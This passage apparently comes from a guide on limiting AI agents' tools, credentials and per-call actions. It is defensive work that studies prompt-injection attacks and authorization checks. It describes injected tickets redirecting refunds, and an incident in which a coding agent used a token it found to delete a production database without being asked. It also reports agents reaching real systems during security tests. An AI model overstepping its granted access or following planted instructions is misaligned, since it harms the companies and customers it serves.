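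## Removing unsafe actions from the agent's reach

The shop's map shows that a customer's ticket can lead the agent to email someone's address to a stranger, and nothing outside the model prevents this. Before the agent reads its first ticket, the shop can change which tools the agent has, what its credentials permit and where it can send data, so that the harmful request fails no matter how persuasive the ticket is.

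### Fewer and narrower tools

The simplest change is to leave a tool out. If the agent can answer customers without changing ticket statuses, the shop can remove the tool that changes them, which also removes the agent's path to the warehouse program. Companies often connect more operations than they need because one connector bundles many of them. OpenAI points out that searching tickets and administering the ticket service carry different risks, and advises companies to treat every integration as a grant of capability.

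If the agent needs only part of a tool, the shop can separate read access from write access. An agent that looks things up in product documents doesn't need to edit them. The shop can also separate proposing an action from executing it, so that the agent prepares a refund and a person or fixed program decides whether to issue it. This helps only if that person or program makes a real decision, which the warehouse program does not.

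The tools that remain can usually be narrower. A replacement for the shop's email tool could accept only the text of the reply, while the harness fills in the address from the ticket being processed. The model then cannot specify a different recipient.

| Present tool | Narrower tool | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Send email to any address | Reply to the current ticket | Write to anyone except the ticket's author |
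| Look up any order | List the current customer's orders | Read another customer's address |
| Refund any order | Propose a refund on one of the current customer's orders | Pay out money by itself |
| Set any ticket status | Mark the current ticket as answered | Approve a replacement |

The narrower order lookup protects privacy the most, because the agent can't disclose an address it can't read. It works much like Hardy's capability, since the harness supplies one customer's records instead of letting the model request any record. But the shop has to know who the customer is, so customers would have to sign in first. If the web form accepts whatever email address a visitor types, someone could pose as another customer and ask for a refund on that customer's order.

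General-purpose tools are the hardest to limit. A tool that runs any database query can read every table its account has access to, whereas a fixed query with a blank for the customer's number returns only that customer's orders. A command shell is broader still, because it can run any program on the machine and use any credential stored in a file it can read.

Programmers have to write and maintain a separate narrow tool for each operation, and narrow tools don't suit every agent. A coding agent needs to run tests, install packages and try things out, and it can do little of this without a shell. Its limits have to come mainly from the credentials it can use and the environment it runs in.

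### Credentials for one task

A payment provider doesn't know what task an agent is working on. It checks the credential sent with the request. This is often a token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, and some tokens stay valid for years. OpenAI advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared credentials. It recommends that software exchange a broad token for a narrower, short-lived one when the agent needs a particular service.

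Suppose a manager at the shop asks an internal agent to refund £20 on order 4471. The details are illustrative, but the sequence follows OpenAI's guide.

1. The manager signs in through the shop's single sign-on service, which gives the manager's browser a session token.
2. When the manager makes the request, the shop's authorization service creates a task token. This token records the manager, the running copy of the agent and the permitted purpose.
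3. The harness sends the task token back to the authorization service, proves which running copy of the agent it belongs to, and asks for access to the payment provider. The service returns an access token that is valid for five minutes and covers only a refund of up to £20 on order 4471.
4. The harness attaches the access token to its call. The payment provider checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this provider and this action, then issues the refund.

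The exchange in step 3 lets the shop refuse before any credential for the payment provider exists. It also makes each successive token less useful to a thief.

| Stolen credential | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| The manager's session token | Anything the manager can do in any application that accepts the sign-on, including starting new tasks, until the session ends |
| The task token | Obtain access tokens for this refund, but only by also passing as the running agent |
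| The access token | Refund up to £20 on order 4471 within five minutes |
| A permanent payment key, for comparison | Refund any order until the shop cancels the key |

The limit on the task token works only if the authorization service verifies which copy of the agent is making the request. Without that check, anyone who had the token could complete the exchange.

A short lifetime for an access token mainly protects against theft. It does much less against a deceived agent, which needs only a moment to use the token while it is valid. A narrow scope limits what either a thief or a deceived agent can do with the token. A company that shortens the life of its tokens but still lets them be used to refund any order has dealt with the smaller part of the problem.

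### Secrets, networks and the affected system

Many services don't issue tokens this narrow. If the shop's payment provider offers only a key that can refund any order, the shop can store that key with a credential broker, a separate service that holds secrets and either uses them for the agent or issues short-lived tokens in their place. The harness sends the refund request to the broker, which adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. The key never enters the model's context, so the model can't reveal it, whatever instructions a ticket contains.

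The broker protects the key, but if it carries out every refund the agent requests, a deceived agent can still drain the account, and the broker has become another confused deputy. The broker therefore needs its own rules about which refunds to pass on.

A broker also helps little if the agent can read copies of the key in other files. A coding agent may need only one project folder, but programs often leave tokens elsewhere on a developer's computer. Limiting the agent to its project folder puts those tokens out of reach, though the agent can still read any token saved inside the project.

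Network limits control where data can go. For example, OpenAI considers a policy that lets an agent analyse customer records to be incomplete unless the environment also restricts where the agent can send them. A cautious setup blocks every outgoing connection except the ones a task needs, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to a network. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

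A short list of approved destinations can still let an agent reach many others if one approved service will fetch any outside address, as in EchoLeak. The analyst has to find out what each approved destination can contact.

OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A limit in the harness covers only the requests that pass through it. If the payment provider caps the refunds made with a key, the cap also applies to a thief who has copied the key and to any other program at the shop that uses it. The affected system is also a good place to check the values in each request, such as the amount. However, the shop can use only the limits its provider offers.

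### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Press reports differ on which credential the agent used, but the accounts published by PocketOS's founder and its hosting company, Railway, are compatible on that point.

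*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the account of Crane, the founder. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used the command line to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

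Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's software handled the request as it would one from any authorised script.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses its services use. The two accounts differ on whether its permissions could have been narrower. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token has full control, but Abdelwahab lists four levels of access.

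| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces |
| Workspace | One workspace |
| Project | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | Permissions that a user grants to an outside application |

PocketOS's token had account-level access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

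Railway's account therefore contradicts Crane on environments and projects, but Crane may still be right about operations. Railway would have refused the deletion if the token had covered only staging. But PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, and if those belonged to its production service, the token needed access to production. Abdelwahab doesn't describe any account, workspace or project token that can manage domains but not delete storage, so a narrower token of the kind Railway offered might have allowed the same deletion.

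The backups became unavailable along with the database. Crane explains that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and quotes a warning in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

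Abdelwahab describes the same event as a deletion that cascaded from the volume to its backups and made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it later recovered all the data. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before the recovery, which explains why he described a worse loss. Both parties had interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. But in both accounts, one request with one token put the database and the customer's own backups out of the customer's reach, which shows that backups don't protect against a credential that can also delete them.

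A token without permission to delete production storage would have prevented the deletion on its own. The agent could have made the same wrong guess, searched the same files and sent the same request, and Railway would have refused it. If Railway offered no such token for managing production domains, PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by keeping its existing token out of every file the agent could read. Blocking the agent's outgoing connections would have been less dependable, because the agent may well have needed to connect to Railway to work on a staging environment hosted there.

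Two other safeguards didn't stop this request. PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to run destructive commands, but Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

### Test environments with open networks

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents reached systems outside the test environment during security tests. The tests required the agents to break into simulated computers, and the developers had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In each case, a limit meant to confine the agents to the simulation was missing or incomplete.

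Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its partner Irregular had built the test environment, and both companies believed it had no internet connection. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had occurred in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had accessed a real website from a misconfigured Irregular environment.

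In the most serious of these cases, OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had disabled internet access in the test sandboxes but gave them a shared service for installing software packages, which had its own internet connection.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a different gap in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It ran the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

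| Test | Missing limit |
|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Claude and OpenAI models | A network that was really closed, and a check that it was |
| OpenAI's own tests | Isolation of the shared package service from the internet, and monitoring of these tests |
| UK AISI's tests | A boundary on what the agents could do with their internet access |

In Irregular's tests, the prompt said there was no internet access, which was untrue and may have made matters worse. Anthropic at first said that the prompt had led the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A closed network would have worked under either explanation, and nobody would have needed to establish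 what the models believed.

These cases are evidence that people can be wrong about whether a network is closed. They provide little evidence about how often an ordinary office agent would attack anyone, since the agents were instructed to attack something. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default, allow connections only to the model's own API, keep the API keys outside the environment, and verify all of this before every evaluation. OpenAI is building its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

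The shop could apply the same check on a small scale. Before it relies on a network limit, someone can run a harmless program in the agent's environment and have it try to contact an address outside the approved list. They should also test whether any approved service will fetch that address for the program.

### How access accumulates

An agent's reach can grow again after a company has narrowed it, as when an update lets a read-only connector write data. If this happens to the connector for the shop's document store, the agent's next session will include the new editing operation, because the harness loads the connector's list of tools when a session starts.

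If the shop issued a read-only key, the document store refuses the edit. But if it issued a general key because the connector could only search at the time, the agent can now change the returns policy. The original approval was reasonable, but it relied on a limit in the connector's code, which the connector's maker could change. A read-only key would have been redundant while that limit was in place, but it became essential once the update removed it.

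OpenAI recommends a registry of approved capabilities and a gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't use a tool just because it can discover it. For the shop, the gateway would allow searches and block the unapproved edits. Someone has to keep the registry current, and the gateway can't block tools that the agent reaches by another route, such as a shell.

Credentials also accumulate. The shop might give its agent access to a courier's website in March to trace some lost parcels, to a marketing system in June and to the supplier database in September. Each grant makes sense at the time, but it stays in place because nobody has a reason to remove it. By the end of the year, a single hostile ticket can get the agent to use all of these credentials, including in combinations that no one reviewed. A thief who takes over the agent's runtime gets all of them too.

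On a developer's computer, an agent can gain authority that nobody granted it. The agent runs with the developer's access to files, so it can reach tokens left over from old jobs. PocketOS had never decided to let its coding agent manage storage, or even domains, but it had saved a token on a machine where the agent later ran.

An agent with temporary credentials loses access unless someone renews them. OpenAI advises companies to end temporary authority when a task ends. As part of a wider security effort that began in April, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Companies that can't yet replace their permanent keys could at least list when the agent last used each one and cancel those it no longer needs.

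### When narrow rights get in the way

The main objection to narrowing an agent's rights is that it prevents useful work. People value an agent partly because it can deal with steps that nobody planned. If a customer's parcel is lost, an agent without access to the courier's website can't find it, and an employee has to take over. After a few such failures, employees may start pasting customer records into an agent on a personal account, which the company can't limit or monitor. The controls would then have made the company's data less safe.

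OpenAI accepts that controls which make legitimate work difficult can discourage adoption or drive users to less governed alternatives. PocketOS's token suggests that this can happen easily even when users aren't hostile to security. By Railway's own account, the broadest token was the easiest to create, and PocketOS created it for a job that needed far less access.

OpenAI recommends widening access temporarily when a legitimate task goes beyond its original scope. The agent pauses and requests a new decision, whoever is responsible can grant the extra access for a limited time, and the company re-evaluates the task afterwards. For the lost parcel, an employee might allow the agent to read one tracking record for an hour. OpenAI also recommends telling operators which boundary blocked the task and what evidence would justify an exception, because people who receive only a refusal can do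 nothing except look for a way around it.

Temporary grants work well when unusual requests are rare and someone can answer them quickly. If approval takes until the next morning, the customer waits and the employee is again tempted to use another tool. If requests arrive every few minutes, the person approving them may stop reading them, and the temporary grants then amount to permanent access. Frequent requests for the same thing can mean that the agent's normal rights are too narrow for its job. The shop could then add a small read-only tool for tracking records, which would be safer than repeatedly approving the same exception.

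OpenAI gives no measurements showing that temporary grants keep people from turning to unmanaged agents, and because it sells agents, it benefits if companies believe they can use them both widely and safely. The case for temporary grants is still stronger than the case for granting broad rights from the start, because a company hears about a blocked task much sooner than about excess access, which is also the reason for fail-safe defaults.

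OpenAI also suggests giving a new agent a clearly defined purpose while confidence in it is still growing, and expanding its capabilities as evidence builds up that its limits work. The evidence has to be about the limits, because weeks of good behaviour, like those of Yue's agent, show only that the agent rarely tested them.

### Standards for agent identity

A company that wants to issue tokens that each cover one task needs its sign-on service, its agents and its outside suppliers to agree on what those tokens contain. General standards for signing in and delegating access already exist, but standards bodies are still working out how to apply them to agents, which act for a user while having their own identity.

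NIST began its work on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, reports over 600 formal responses and confirms that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is planning the project. According to Biometric Update, the final product will be a practice guide with examples built from commercially available technology. The guide would show companies how to assemble a working system, but following it would be voluntary.

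NIST has also started a series of blog posts on agent identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

NIST's guidance on tokens in general is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published final guidelines for federal agencies and cloud providers on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, Jadhav (2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those that programs use to call other services. The guidance is relevant to agents because their tokens can be stolen too, but a well-protected token can still carry far too much authority.

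The Internet Engineering Task Force has no standard for agents yet. OpenAI's guide cites a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which had reached its fourth version, numbered 03, by August 2026. It is an individual draft, which means the task force has not endorsed it. Companies can borrow ideas from it, but a supplier that builds to the current text may have to change its software later.

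With the Model Context Protocol, the company that runs a server still decides how much access a connection grants. Abdelwahab writes that users of Railway's server sign in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and that the agent's software receives short-lived tokens, so no token has to be stored in a file. Before Railway published this description, Crane warned that the same server relied on the authorization model that had let an agent delete his database.

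An agent can misuse any tool it is allowed to call, so Abdelwahab goes too far in also maintaining that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. If the set includes a tool that deletes a database, and the user has given the agent access to the production project, the agent can delete the production database with just a short-lived token. A buyer who learns that a service supports MCP still has to ask which operations its tokens permit.

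## Checking each requested action before it runs

After the shop has narrowed its agent's tools and credentials, the agent can still misuse the tools it has left. For example, it still needs to propose refunds, so a program has to decide which proposals go through. This is called per-call authorization, which means checking each action request, including its argument values, before it runs.

### Offering a tool and authorising its use

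Suppose the refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination account, because some customers' cards have expired since they paid. A typical harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, such as that the amount is a number and the account looks like an account number. An attacker's account number passes because it has the same form as anyone else's.

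*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls choosing which tools to offer an agent "capability gating" and argues that common agent software treats it as authorization. If the harness runs any well-formed call to the refund tool, the model's request also serves as its permission. A hostile ticket that changes the account number in the request then redirects the refund.

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The question was whether each toolkit checks a call's argument values against a policy before running the call, and refuses the call if the check fails. None of the three did this by default.

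| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it does with the argument values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool's name and, in common cases, the form of the arguments | Passes them to the tool; other code can observe the call but has no guaranteed veto |
| LlamaIndex | The tool's name | Passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Whether the action is on a fixed list; the payment key has its own limits | Forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values to Stripe |

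These are missing defaults rather than hidden flaws, since developers can add an approval step in LangChain or LlamaIndex. The audit also didn't cover any checks Stripe runs on its own servers. But a developer who assumes the toolkit handles authorization will end up with no authorization checks.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) support the finding in *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization in any of the three frameworks. They sell a product that fills this gap, but they also point out that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system. The Model Context Protocol did somewhat better, because its authorization rules tie each token to one server.

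The gap also matters when nobody is attacking. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel non-refundable bookings. The company's rule against this is in a document that the model is supposed to follow, but the cancellation tool runs any well-formed request. When the model overlooks the rule, the tool cancels the booking and nothing reports an error.

### The ScopeGate algorithm

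Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a small program that runs between the model and the tools. It makes its decisions without a language model. For each action request, it goes through these steps in order.

1. If the policy doesn't list the tool, deny the request.
2. For each argument that the policy restricts, deny the request unless the value is in the allowed set.
3. If the tool moves money, deny the request unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
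4. If the policy requires an idempotency key for the tool, deny the request unless the surrounding software has supplied one. This key is a unique label that lets a payment provider recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
5. Allow a request that has passed every check. If an error occurs at any point, deny it.

Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund £20 on order 5120. The policy allows refunds of up to £50, and only to the account the customer paid from, which ends in 1881. The model might request a £20 refund to that account, or hostile text might lead it to request that the money go to an account ending in 0999 instead.

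| Check | Legitimate request | Redirected request |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refund tool listed? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the destination in the allowed set? | Yes, 1881 | No, 0999: denied |
| Is the amount finite and within £50? | Yes, £20 | Not reached |
| Is there an idempotency key? | Yes | Not reached |
| Result | The refund goes ahead | The payment provider receives nothing |

Mellafe Zuvic ran a similar comparison with LangChain and a simulated payment system, using a prepared call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal path ran the call, while ScopeGate denied the same call because the new account wasn't in the allowed set.

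The algorithm denies unlisted tools by default, but it allows any value for an argument that the policy doesn't restrict, because step 2 checks only restricted arguments. If the shop restricted the destination but forgot to restrict the order number, ScopeGate would allow a refund of another customer's order to this customer's account. It would also allow a refund to the right customer if a supplier's false returns policy had prompted it, because the request doesn't record who influenced it.

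Comparing values is harder when one thing can have several names, so the check has to establish what an argument refers to. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested agents that could delete files only within a certain scope. In some trials, the requested path went through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. A check that used only the text of the path allowed all 34 attempts to escape the scope this way, while a hardened check denied them all.

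A gate also needs the full details of the action it is checking. PocketOS's coding agent sent its deletion request from the command line, so a gate that checked only the tool's name would have detected that the agent was running a command, but not that the command contained a deletion request.

### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

The people who operate the agent must supply ScopeGate's list of tools, allowed sets and ceilings. Hostile text can change the account in the model's request, but not the allowed set that ScopeGate checks the account against. If the model also supplied that set, an attacker could get past the check by changing both.

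Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to indirect influence, so no part of the policy may derive from a model's output at any stage. Suppose ScopeGate took the allowed account from the customer's profile, and the agent had another tool for updating profiles. A hostile ticket could make the agent put the attacker's account in the profile and then request the refund, which ScopeGate would allow. The shop could avoid this by taking the account from its payment records, which the agent can't edit, and fixing its value before the session starts. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, similarly lets the agent request actions but not change the policy, register trusted values or issue approvals.

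A policy fixed in advance suits a support agent, whose job hardly varies, better than a general assistant. If a user asks an assistant to work through a to-do list in an email from Alice, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to draft a policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Fixed code then compares the old and new policies. If the new one only removes permissions, it takes effect at once, but if it allows any call that the old one didn't, it needs approval.

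Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the system approved every policy expansion automatically. When people reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read.

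Mellafe Zuvic's rule would exclude this design, because a model writes the policy. The first draft carries less risk than later ones, because the model writes it from the user's request before reading any outside text. Later drafts may reflect hostile text, and the comparison only detects that a policy now allows more than before. The approver still has to judge whether Alice wanted the extra action.

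### How ScopeGate performed

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared requests that were meant to fail. These included account names with look-alike letters or invisible characters, values of the wrong type, misspelled tool names and strange amounts.

An earlier version of the check allowed one of the strange amounts, "not a number" (NaN), which computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that denies amounts greater than £50 allows it. The rule was right, but the code didn't enforce it for NaN, a value nobody would enter on a refund form. The corrected check requires the amount to be finite and within the range.

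Mellafe Zuvic also had a language model attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds, telling it the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine other requests were malformed, and two were harmless and went through. ScopeGate gives the same answer to the same request every time, so these results show only that it handled these particular inputs correctly. They can't be read as a chance of failure on each attempt, as injection rates can. An untested input could still expose another bug like the one with NaN, and that input would then succeed every time.

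ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate requests in a separate test. Ten requests are too few to show that it would rarely interfere with normal work, especially since a real policy would have many more rules.

Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when hostile text presented it as part of the user's task, to find out how often such a gate would be needed. The mean rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. A shop with thousands of tickets a day has good reason to choose a cheaper model, so the agents that handle the most hostile text may be the ones most likely to act on it.

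Results varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini attempted the call every time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 98% of the time. The flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some other flagships had high rates. Companies have since released newer models, and the attacks were all single-turn and came from one author's collection. The sweep counted attempts in a sandbox, where no money could move. In a separate simulation of a payment agent, GPT-4o mini and another cheap model each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied every attempt.

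### Requests that are harmful only in combination

The simplest harmful combination is the same action repeated. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call separately, so the shop still needs its cap on total refunds and needs to keep the count carefully. *Agenra* counts an attempt against the limit even if the tool then fails or its result is unknown. This is prudent for payments, because the money may have moved even if no confirmation arrived.

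Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the agent may look up orders and email a courier about lost parcels. An attacker writes a delivery note with instructions to look up a customer's past purchases and include them in an email to the courier. The lookup passes the check, and so does the courier's address, which is in the allowed set. The purchases are in the body of the email, which is free text, and nobody can list every acceptable email in advance.

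*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes checking each request against what has already happened in the session. In this design, called the Agentic Principal Chain, software outside the model keeps a signed record of the task, the authority passed to each agent, and the types of action the agents have taken. A request must pass six checks.

1. The agent making it has a verified identity in the chain that leads back to the user.
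2. The action, the resource and the type of data are within the authority passed to that agent. The action also doesn't complete a forbidden combination or exceed a budget.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay it from another session.
4. If the action could do serious harm, it has a single-use approval for exactly that action.
5. The audit log is available to record it.
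6. It fits the task that the user declared at the start.

The second check would stop the leak to the courier. The policy lists pairs of action types that are not allowed in the same session, such as reading confidential data and sending data outside. When the agent looks up the purchases, the software records "read confidential data", and it then denies the email. The policy can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a record, copying it into a file and sending the file to a colleague.

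Authority can only shrink as one agent delegates to another. A sub-agent receives the overlap between its parent's rights and the rights of its own role, and it inherits every forbidden combination. In Surapani and colleagues' example, the user asked only for a summary of some invoices, so the finance sub-agent would have received no right to pay them.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome, but the proof depends on two main conditions. For each forbidden outcome, the policy must list a pair of action types that the outcome requires, and the software must handle requests one at a time. If it handled them simultaneously, two sub-agents could make requests at the same moment, and each request would pass because the other sub-agent's action wasn't yet on record.

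Muruaga supplied the attacker's tool call directly, so that the test of the checks would not depend on how easily a model is deceived. In the AgentDojo tests, this call came immediately after the agent's first legitimate call. InjecAgent, the other benchmark in the table, provides prepared attack cases.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Successful without the checks | Successful with them |
|---|---|---|---|
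| InjecAgent | Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Altering or creating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 60.4% are single actions that the agent had the right to take but that were harmful because of their argument values. The Agentic Principal Chain doesn't examine those values in detail, so it could allow the redirected refund that ScopeGate denies. ScopeGate has no record of earlier calls, so it would allow the email to the courier. The shop would need both kinds of check.

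The data-theft result also depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed a single pair, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of the InjecAgent data-theft cases instead of none. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded, four of them because the list didn't forbid reading and then deleting. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, so the software couldn't, for example, distinguish an attacker's calendar entry from one the user wanted.

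The checks also blocked legitimate work. Muruaga ran 949 combinations of a user task and an attack with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the checks, the agent completed the user's task in about 84% of them. This completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software denied every request that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those requests. With the simulated person, the rate fell by 10.0 points for banking tasks and did not fall for travel tasks.

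The shop's own agent shows how such losses arise. It looks up a customer's order and emails the customer about it, so it has to read private data and then send some of it outside. A rule forbidding that sequence would stop the agent from doing its job. To avoid this, the shop would have to treat replying to the current customer as a different type of action from writing to anyone else, and each such distinction is more policy to write and get right.

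An attacker can also spread the actions over several sessions, because the history resets each time. If the agent saves a customer's purchases in its notes during one session and emails the notes in the next, neither session contains the forbidden pair. Muruaga acknowledges this gap. The evidence is also limited because all the benchmarks are artificial and Muruaga designed the tests that use adaptive attacks.

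Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, observed a similar failure in a calendar assistant that ran on Qwen3-30B and that nobody was attacking. Every action the assistant took passed its own check, but in 22 of 60 runs the actions together disclosed more than the user had agreed to. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented all the oversharing and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never overshared, so how much a missing check matters depends partly on the model.

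A monitor can miss some leaks even when it sees the full session history. Suppose a user lets an assistant share when they are free but not why they are busy. The assistant offers one free slot when the user has an ordinary meeting, and a different free slot when the meeting is a confidential job interview. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice reveals something about the interview. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees only one run at a time can't detect this without raising false alarms, because the leak is in the difference between two runs, and each run could have come from an assistant that was behaving properly.

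When nine language models judged such cases one step at a time, eight never objected, and the ninth objected about as rarely as it did to harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine caught the leak every time. In practice, it is simpler to prevent the leak by giving the assistant only the free and busy times, so that the reason for a meeting can't affect its choice. The proof doesn't show that such leaks are common, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 80 runs.

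### A permitted payment outside the task

OpenAI's invoice agent tried to renew a document-signing subscription. The payment could have passed every step of ScopeGate, because the vendor and amount were both permitted and it required no forbidden combination.

OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle the renewal.

| Who handles it | An approved invoice | The subscription renewal |
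|---|---|---|
| Employee | Reviews and submits it | Recognises a new commitment and refers it to someone else |
| Conventional software | Matches it to fixed rules and processes it | Stops, because no rule covers it |
| Agent | Interprets the request and uses its tools | May infer that renewing helps with the task, and try to pay |

The agent is useful because it doesn't stop every time something unexpected happens, but here that leads it to take on a contract. Its reason is plausible, since a lapsed subscription would delay the invoices. OpenAI concludes that the agent's authority should be limited to its task, and that a new commitment should need independent approval.

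A program can enforce that limit only if it can detect a new commitment. The Agentic Principal Chain's sixth check compares each request with a task declaration, which the user or the surrounding software must write before the model begins work. But if the declaration only permits "pay approved vendors", the renewal passes this check. This weakness let 14 attacks through in AgentDojo.

The company could make the difference visible by having the payment tool take the number of an approved invoice instead of a vendor and an amount. The tool would read the rest from the accounting system. The renewal has no approved invoice, so the tool would refuse it and an employee could decide. If the signing company later sent a renewal invoice and an employee approved it, the agent could pay it, and a person would have accepted the contract.

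A second language model could also check for requests that seem to fall outside the task. It might well distinguish a renewal from an invoice without a written rule about renewals. OpenAI treats such reviews as advisory and warns against relying on them alone to prevent actions that must not happen automatically.

### Who writes the policies, and how errors show up

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 14 of 21 agent products let people write policies for their agents. They add that products usually fall back on ordinary-language policies, such as a file of project rules, that work only if the model follows them. That claim is too broad for at least one of their examples, the coding agent Claude Code, which also has allow, ask and deny rules that its software enforces.

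Researchers have paid far more attention to enforcing policies than to writing them. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found that every enforcement mechanism it covered relied on a correct policy from a trustworthy author. If a developer at the shop types a ceiling of £500 instead of the £50 the manager agreed on, ScopeGate will enforce the £500 ceiling.

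Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, two researchers at Apple, measured how often such errors occur when a language model turns written access rules into code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a single prompt produced a correct policy for only 15.3% of 372 rules. The share rose to 50.3% when the software broke each rule into parts, checked the parts against a list of valid terms and tested the result. The code also had to pass a style check, so not every failure was a security hole.

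Many were, however, and the faulty code often ran without complaint. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four common errors.

- The rule forbids something, but the code contains no active rule against it.
- The code leaves out a condition, such as "for their own team".
- The code gives a right to everyone in a role, so "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- The code returns no answer for a request that no rule covers, and the system that asked may treat that as permission.

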